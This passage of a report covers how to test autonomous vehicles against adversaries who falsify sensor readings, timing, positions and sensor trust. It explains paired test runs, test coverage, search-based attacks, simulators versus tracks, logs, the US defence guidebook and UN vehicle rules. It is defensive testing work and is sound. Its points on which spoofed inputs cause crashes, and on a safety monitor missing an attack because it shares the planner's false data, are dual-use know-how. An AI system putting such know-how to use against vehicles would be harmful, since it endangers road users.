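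But these attacks altered digital images from a small public data set. Stickers tuned on substitute models mostly failed against production cars, as described earlier. Inside knowledge helps some attacks much more than others, so a result such as "no failures in 30 attacks" means little unless the test record also states what the attacker knew, which sources they could alter, and how many attempts they had.

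The next step is to choose the decisions that matter. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in how a system controls something. A system can create a hazard by failing to take an action, taking it when it shouldn't, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it for too long or too short a time. For example, a car approaching a lorry might fail to brake, brake unnecessarily, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon.

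In a guidebook case study, a team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through its mandatory safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. In the programme described here, testers can estimate the decision margin for each unsafe action and start with the action that has the smallest margin.

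### One route at a time, then two

Testing one route at a time shows which change caused a failure. Each altered run also needs an unaltered run for comparison, with the same scenario and starting speed and, in a simulator, the same random sensor noise. If both runs end in a collision, the alteration probably isn't the cause.

Suppose testers run 200 such pairs. In 12 pairs only the altered run ends in a collision, in two pairs only the unaltered run does, and in the rest both runs end the same way. If the alteration had no effect, the collision in each of the 14 mismatched pairs would be equally likely to occur in either run, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

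An altered run and an unaltered run can be identical apart from the alteration and its effects only when the simulator and the software are repeatable. Testers can check repeatability by running the unaltered version twice. On a track, wind, light and tyre temperature keep changing, so testers can instead do the altered and unaltered runs in random order.

Two alterations that are harmless separately can cause a crash together. In the earlier braking example, the car has a margin of 5 m. A range reading that is 3 m too long makes the car brake 3 m late, and so does a delay of 0.15 s. Either one alone leaves 2 m to spare, but together they delay braking by 6 m, and the car hits the lorry at 3.2 m/s. If the range reading is 3 m too short instead, the two errors cancel, so a test that combines alterations without regard to their direction could miss the danger.

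Single-route results help testers choose which combinations to try. If one alteration uses 60% of the margin and another uses 50%, the pair is worth testing. Adding the percentages can underestimate the danger, because one alteration may increase the influence of another. In the earlier localization example, false GNSS positions could cause an error of at most 0.12 m, but this maximum rose to 5.4 m when the LiDAR was made less accurate. Testers should therefore also try pairs in which one alteration weakens a source and the other falsifies the source the system then relies on.

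### What 50, 300 or 800 runs can show

Counting time and place separately gives four routes. With five strengths of alteration, four onset times and ten driving scenarios, the number of combinations is

4 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 800

In a repeatable simulator, one unaltered run can serve as the comparison run for all 80 altered runs in the same scenario, so testing every combination once takes 810 runs. At two minutes each, they would take 27 hours on one computer. On a track, each altered run needs its own comparison run. If every run took 15 minutes, the same tests would take 400 hours.

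A common shortcut is to test every pair of settings together in at least one run. There are 50 pairs of scenario and strength, and each run can include only one of them, so this takes at least 50 runs. If arranged carefully, those 50 runs can also cover all the other pairs. With an unaltered run for each, the track programme takes 25 hours.

The shortcut can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. For example, the 0.5 s delay in the braking example causes a crash at 20 m/s but not at 10 m/s, so the failure needs a particular route, strength and scenario. A 50-run plan tests each strength once in each scenario, using only one of the four routes, so it has a one in four chance of revealing such a failure. Covering every combination of route, strength and scenario takes at least 200 runs.

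Testing routes in pairs greatly increases the number of combinations. There are six pairs, and if each route in a pair has its own strength and onset time, each route has 20 settings. Across the ten scenarios, that makes 6 × 20 × 20 × 10 = 24,000 combinations. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations once weather, terrain, other traffic and adversary actions are included.

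In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue that designed experiments can't guarantee coverage of a complex autonomous system, because its response to small changes in input can be highly irregular. The Department of Defense still recommends such experiments, partly because they get more information from fewer runs. These positions can both be right, because a 50-run plan is an efficient way to look for failures even though finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

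Random testing supports a different claim. If each run has a probability p of failure, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 random runs is about 5%. Testers who see none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only if conditions occur with the same probabilities in use as in the test. Sparrow and colleagues point out that those probabilities are probably unknown for an autonomous system even when there is no adversary.

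An adversary makes the claim much less useful. Suppose exactly one of the 800 combinations always causes a crash. There is a 69% chance that 300 random runs will miss it. The 1% limit would still be correct, since each random run has only a 0.125% chance of including that combination. But an adversary who finds the combination and can recreate it can cause a crash every time. In the driving simulations described earlier, delays caused far more collisions when an attacker had learned where to place them than when they were random.

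Some runs should therefore come from a search, in which a person or a program uses the result of each run to choose the next. The searcher should have the same access, knowledge and number of attempts that the testers assume the adversary has. If a search of 300 attempts finds nothing, that is evidence about the search method used, and a better one might still succeed.

A search can also find the boundary between safe and unsafe settings in few runs. If an error of 20 m causes a crash and an error of zero doesn't, repeatedly halving the interval locates a boundary to within half a metre in six runs, whereas trying every half-metre takes 40. However, a larger error isn't always more dangerous, because a filter's gate may reject a sudden 10 m error and accept one of 4 m. Testers should therefore try several widely spaced settings first, then halve the intervals between neighbouring settings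 that gave different results.

### Recordings, simulators, real hardware and roads

Testers can feed recorded sensor data to the software, run the software in a simulated world, connect real equipment to a simulated world (*hardware in the loop*), or drive a real vehicle. The table compares how well each method can reproduce the four routes.

| Method | Content | Time | Place | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
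| Recorded data | Altered readings and images | Delays between recorded streams, but not attacks on live clocks | False positions, but not the steering that follows | Wrong matches and weights, but not their effect on later sensor data |
| Simulation | Any value, if the sensor model is accurate enough | Delays and false stamps, if the model includes the network | False positions and the resulting movement | The full chain of effects, if sensor errors are realistic |
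| Hardware in the loop | False signals fed to real receivers | Real clocks, networks and processing delays | Simulated satellite signals | Real equipment's response to a simulated scene |
| Field trial | Real light, weather and reflections | Real delays, in few conditions | Real movement, with legal limits on false radio signals | Real objects and sensors, in few arrangements |

Replaying recorded data can give a wrong result because the recording doesn't change when the software makes a different decision. Suppose the car uses the earlier braking threshold of v²/10 + 5 metres. In the recording, it starts braking 45 m from the lorry and stops 5 m away from it. Testers then replay the recording with 10 m added to every range.

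As the recorded car slows, the braking threshold falls at the same rate as the true range. The false range stays 10 m above the threshold, so the software never gives the command to brake, although the recorded car stops safely. In a closed-loop test, the car would start braking 10 m late and hit the lorry, as in the earlier example. The replay shows that the alteration changes the decision, but gives the wrong result for both the braking and the outcome.

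Simulation includes the car's reaction, but it may leave out the sensor noise that makes an attack work. As described earlier, false GPS positions had almost no effect on Apollo's localization in a synthetic drive without noise. Simulation can also miss attacks that depend on processing time. To test an image that slows down perception, as in the SlowTrack attack, testers need to run the perception software on the car's own computer or an accurate model of it.

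The Department of Defense recommends running the vehicle's actual software in the simulator where practical, and using simulation to supplement live tests rather than replace them. It also recommends alternating between methods that allow many runs and more realistic methods that allow few. For instance, testers could run all 800 combinations in simulation, repeat a 50-run plan with hardware in the loop, and use the track for the combinations that came closest to a crash.

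Testers should compare the spread of results between methods as well as the average. Suppose the car stops an average of 5 m short of the lorry both in simulation and on the track, but the standard deviation is 0.5 m in simulation and 2 m on the track. If the distances are normally distributed, a collision is practically impossible in simulation but occurs in about 0.6% of track runs. Testers who compared only the averages would conclude that the simulator was accurate.

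### What each run should measure

A single pass or fail result combines several questions that need separate answers. In the table's example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 100 m from the lorry when a 10 m range error begins. An alarm triggers braking 2.9 seconds later.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | The action differs from the unaltered twin's by more than a set amount | Braking starts 0.15 s late |
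| Harm | The physical result breaks a safety or operating limit | None, because the car stops 2 m short |
| Time to detection | The time from the first altered report to the alarm | 2.9 s, which is 0.1 s before the last safe moment to brake |
| Recovery | The time from the end of the alteration until the world model is correct and normal operation resumes | 1.2 s |
| False alarms | Alarms per hour of unaltered operation | Two in 1,000 hours |

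A changed decision and harm need separate entries because, in the example, the alteration delays braking without causing a collision. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4.5 m/s², the same delay would cause one, although without the alteration the car would still stop in time. Needless stops should also count as harm, because otherwise a car that stopped at every slight disagreement would get an excellent score.

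Measuring the false alarm rate takes much more operating time than the other measurements. To show with 95% confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours without a false alarm. Recordings of ordinary journeys work well for this, because testers can run the alarm on them without reproducing the car's reaction. The recordings should include tunnels, bad weather and temporary road layouts, where sources are most likely to disagree without an attack.

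### Logs that show where a decision went wrong

These measures show that something went wrong but not where. If the car doesn't brake, the fault could be in the sensor or in the software's perception, reasoning or action selection.

Sparrow and colleagues use the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 to illustrate the problem. The software might have mistaken her for a harmless object or misjudged her position, both errors of perception. It might have wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, an error of reasoning. Or it might have identified the danger correctly but left the response to the safety driver, because too many earlier warnings had been false. The investigation was still under way, so these were only possibilities, but each would have needed a different fix.

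Testers can distinguish such cases for the car and the lorry by recording the data at every step. Suppose the true range is 45 m.

- If the radar reading is 55 m, the false value entered at or before the sensor.
- If the reading is 45 m but the world model contains 55 m, the error is in timing, place, matching or weighting.
- If the world model is correct but the software predicts that the lorry will drive off, the error is in reasoning.
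- If the world model and prediction are both correct and the car still doesn't brake, the error is in the selection of the action.

The logs also need to include the time stamps, coordinate transforms, possible matches and source weights, because an error in any of these could turn a correct reading of 45 m into an estimate of 55 m.

Internal data can be hard to interpret. Sparrow and colleagues explain that a machine's world model may differ greatly from a person's, and that the information it needs depends on its task. They also distinguish a wrong world model from an incomplete one. A car whose model omits temperature may have the correct range to the lorry and still brake too late on ice. An end-to-end system may have no stored range to inspect, so testers must rely more on comparing its actions with those of the unaltered twin.

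Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) report in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another IDA paper, that commercial secrecy had already kept testers from examining several systems that would otherwise have been open to inspection. They recommend building data recording into the system from the start. Recording uses processing time and storage, so testers should check that it doesn't delay the reports.

### What the US guidebook asks for

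The Department of Defense guidebook on testing military autonomous systems isn't a directive. It says that an adversary can disrupt, deny or falsify the information on data links, and that there may be no human operator to notice when information makes no sense. It also warns that few proven test techniques exist for these problems.

The guidebook's section on adversarial testing recommends repeated tests with different kinds of attack, simulated opponents that behave realistically, and checks on each layer of defence. The guidebook also recommends assessing how a successful attack would affect the system's mission, and continuing to test after the system enters service, using teams that deliberately try to make it fail.

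These recommendations would fit all four routes, but the guidebook's section on adversarial testing gives no measures, pass marks or minimum number of attempts, and doesn't specify how much the simulated opponent should know. Two test teams could therefore follow it and get results that can't be compared. The guidebook also omits adversarial testing from its list of methods for achieving adequate coverage, although random or evenly spaced tests are especially likely to miss a failure that an adversary would search for.

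The guidebook also describes *runtime assurance*, in which a separate monitor watches the system and takes over if it becomes unsafe. If testers have validated such a monitor, the guidebook allows weaker evidence about the main software. But a monitor that uses the same false range as the planner will fail to flag the planner's late braking. Testers should therefore list the monitor's sources as dependencies and falsify them together with the planner's.

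### How fast an adversary can find an exploit

Porter and colleagues propose another measure, which compares the time an adversary needs to develop a working attack with the time the defender needs to counter it. Their argument mainly concerns attacks on learned models. They consider it impossible to make a model immune to all such attacks, and describing and patching each one would never end. Each patch can also make the model worse at its main job, so engineers have to retest the model.

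They recommend testing three things: whether attacks developed against an old version of the model still work on a new one, how well a separate defensive program detects or blocks known attacks, and how long the adversary and the defender each take to complete a cycle. The adversary's cycle includes obtaining the model or collecting enough of its inputs and outputs to imitate it. The defender's cycle includes updating, testing and approving the repair.

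A simple calculation shows what the comparison means. Suppose an adversary needs A days to find an attack on each new version and uses it at once. The defender then needs C days to notice the attack and install a repair, after which the adversary has to start again. The share of time during which a working attack exists is

C / (A + C)

If A is 20 days and C is 30 days, the system is vulnerable 60% of the time. Cutting C to 5 days reduces this to 20%. The defender could also release a new version every 15 days, so the adversary never has time to finish. This works only if old attacks fail on new versions, which Porter and colleagues warn isn't guaranteed.

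The time needed to notice an attack is the hardest part to estimate. Zhang and colleagues at RAND describe it as highly variable and partly a matter of luck. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks, installing a software update takes hours, and training people takes weeks. An adversary could also keep an attack secret until it would do the most damage, so the defender wouldn't start this process until it was too late.

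Porter and colleagues suggest using the same comparison for tactics. In 2018, professional players of the video game Dota 2 worked out how to beat OpenAI Five, a team of AI players, within a single game. A retrained version beat the world champions 2–0 the next year. When OpenAI opened it to the public for a few days, some opponents learned to beat it consistently. A system's success against a small group of expert testers may therefore be weak evidence of how it will perform against many people with time to experiment.

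The comparison is also useful for attacks on clocks, positions and trust scores, but repairs may take much longer. Engineers could change a filter's gate with a software update, but a satellite receiver that can't check signatures, or two sensors that share a vulnerable network, might need new equipment. Testers should therefore estimate C separately for each route.

### Duties in the vehicle rules

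UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cyber security, requires a manufacturer or its accredited representative to apply for approval of each vehicle type. It defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). This definition is broad enough to include a false report that reaches unaltered software.

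Only manufacturers can obtain this approval, but according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, they must identify the risks that their supply chains create and pass security requirements on to the suppliers concerned. The list of sources and dependencies described above would help, because it shows where one supplier could affect several sensors.

An annex to the regulation gives examples of threats and defences, including false messages or data sent to the vehicle. According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a representative of the engineering association SAE International objected in January 2023 to listing cryptographic authentication as a defence against satellite spoofing. He agreed that it might be a good defence, but argued that the annex shouldn't include it until production vehicles used it widely.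 Galileo's authentication service, described earlier, didn't begin initial operation until July 2025.

In June 2023, the UN forum that sets vehicle regulations adopted a supplement to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2023). According to a paragraph GlobalAutoRegs quotes, the regulation also makes an exception for older designs in which a defence isn't technically feasible. For approvals first issued before 1 July 2024, and extensions of them, the manufacturer must use another appropriate defence and give the approval authority its assessment of feasibility.

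The same UN forum adopted a broader regulation on 24 June 2026, the first international one for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that its main provisions require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on performance after deployment. Test environments, including virtual ones, must also meet strict credibility standards, and vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

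GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a companion set of technical rules that combines virtual, track and road tests with a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted both documents said in March 2026 that the documents rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

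This approach lets manufacturers design tests for their own sensors and software, but it also makes the quality of their argument more important. A safety case based on 300 failure-free runs should include how the testers chose the conditions, what an adversary could reach, and how thoroughly anyone searched for failures. Monitoring after deployment can't replace that search, because millions of ordinary journeys provide good evidence about faults and false alarms but little about attacks that nobody has tried yet.
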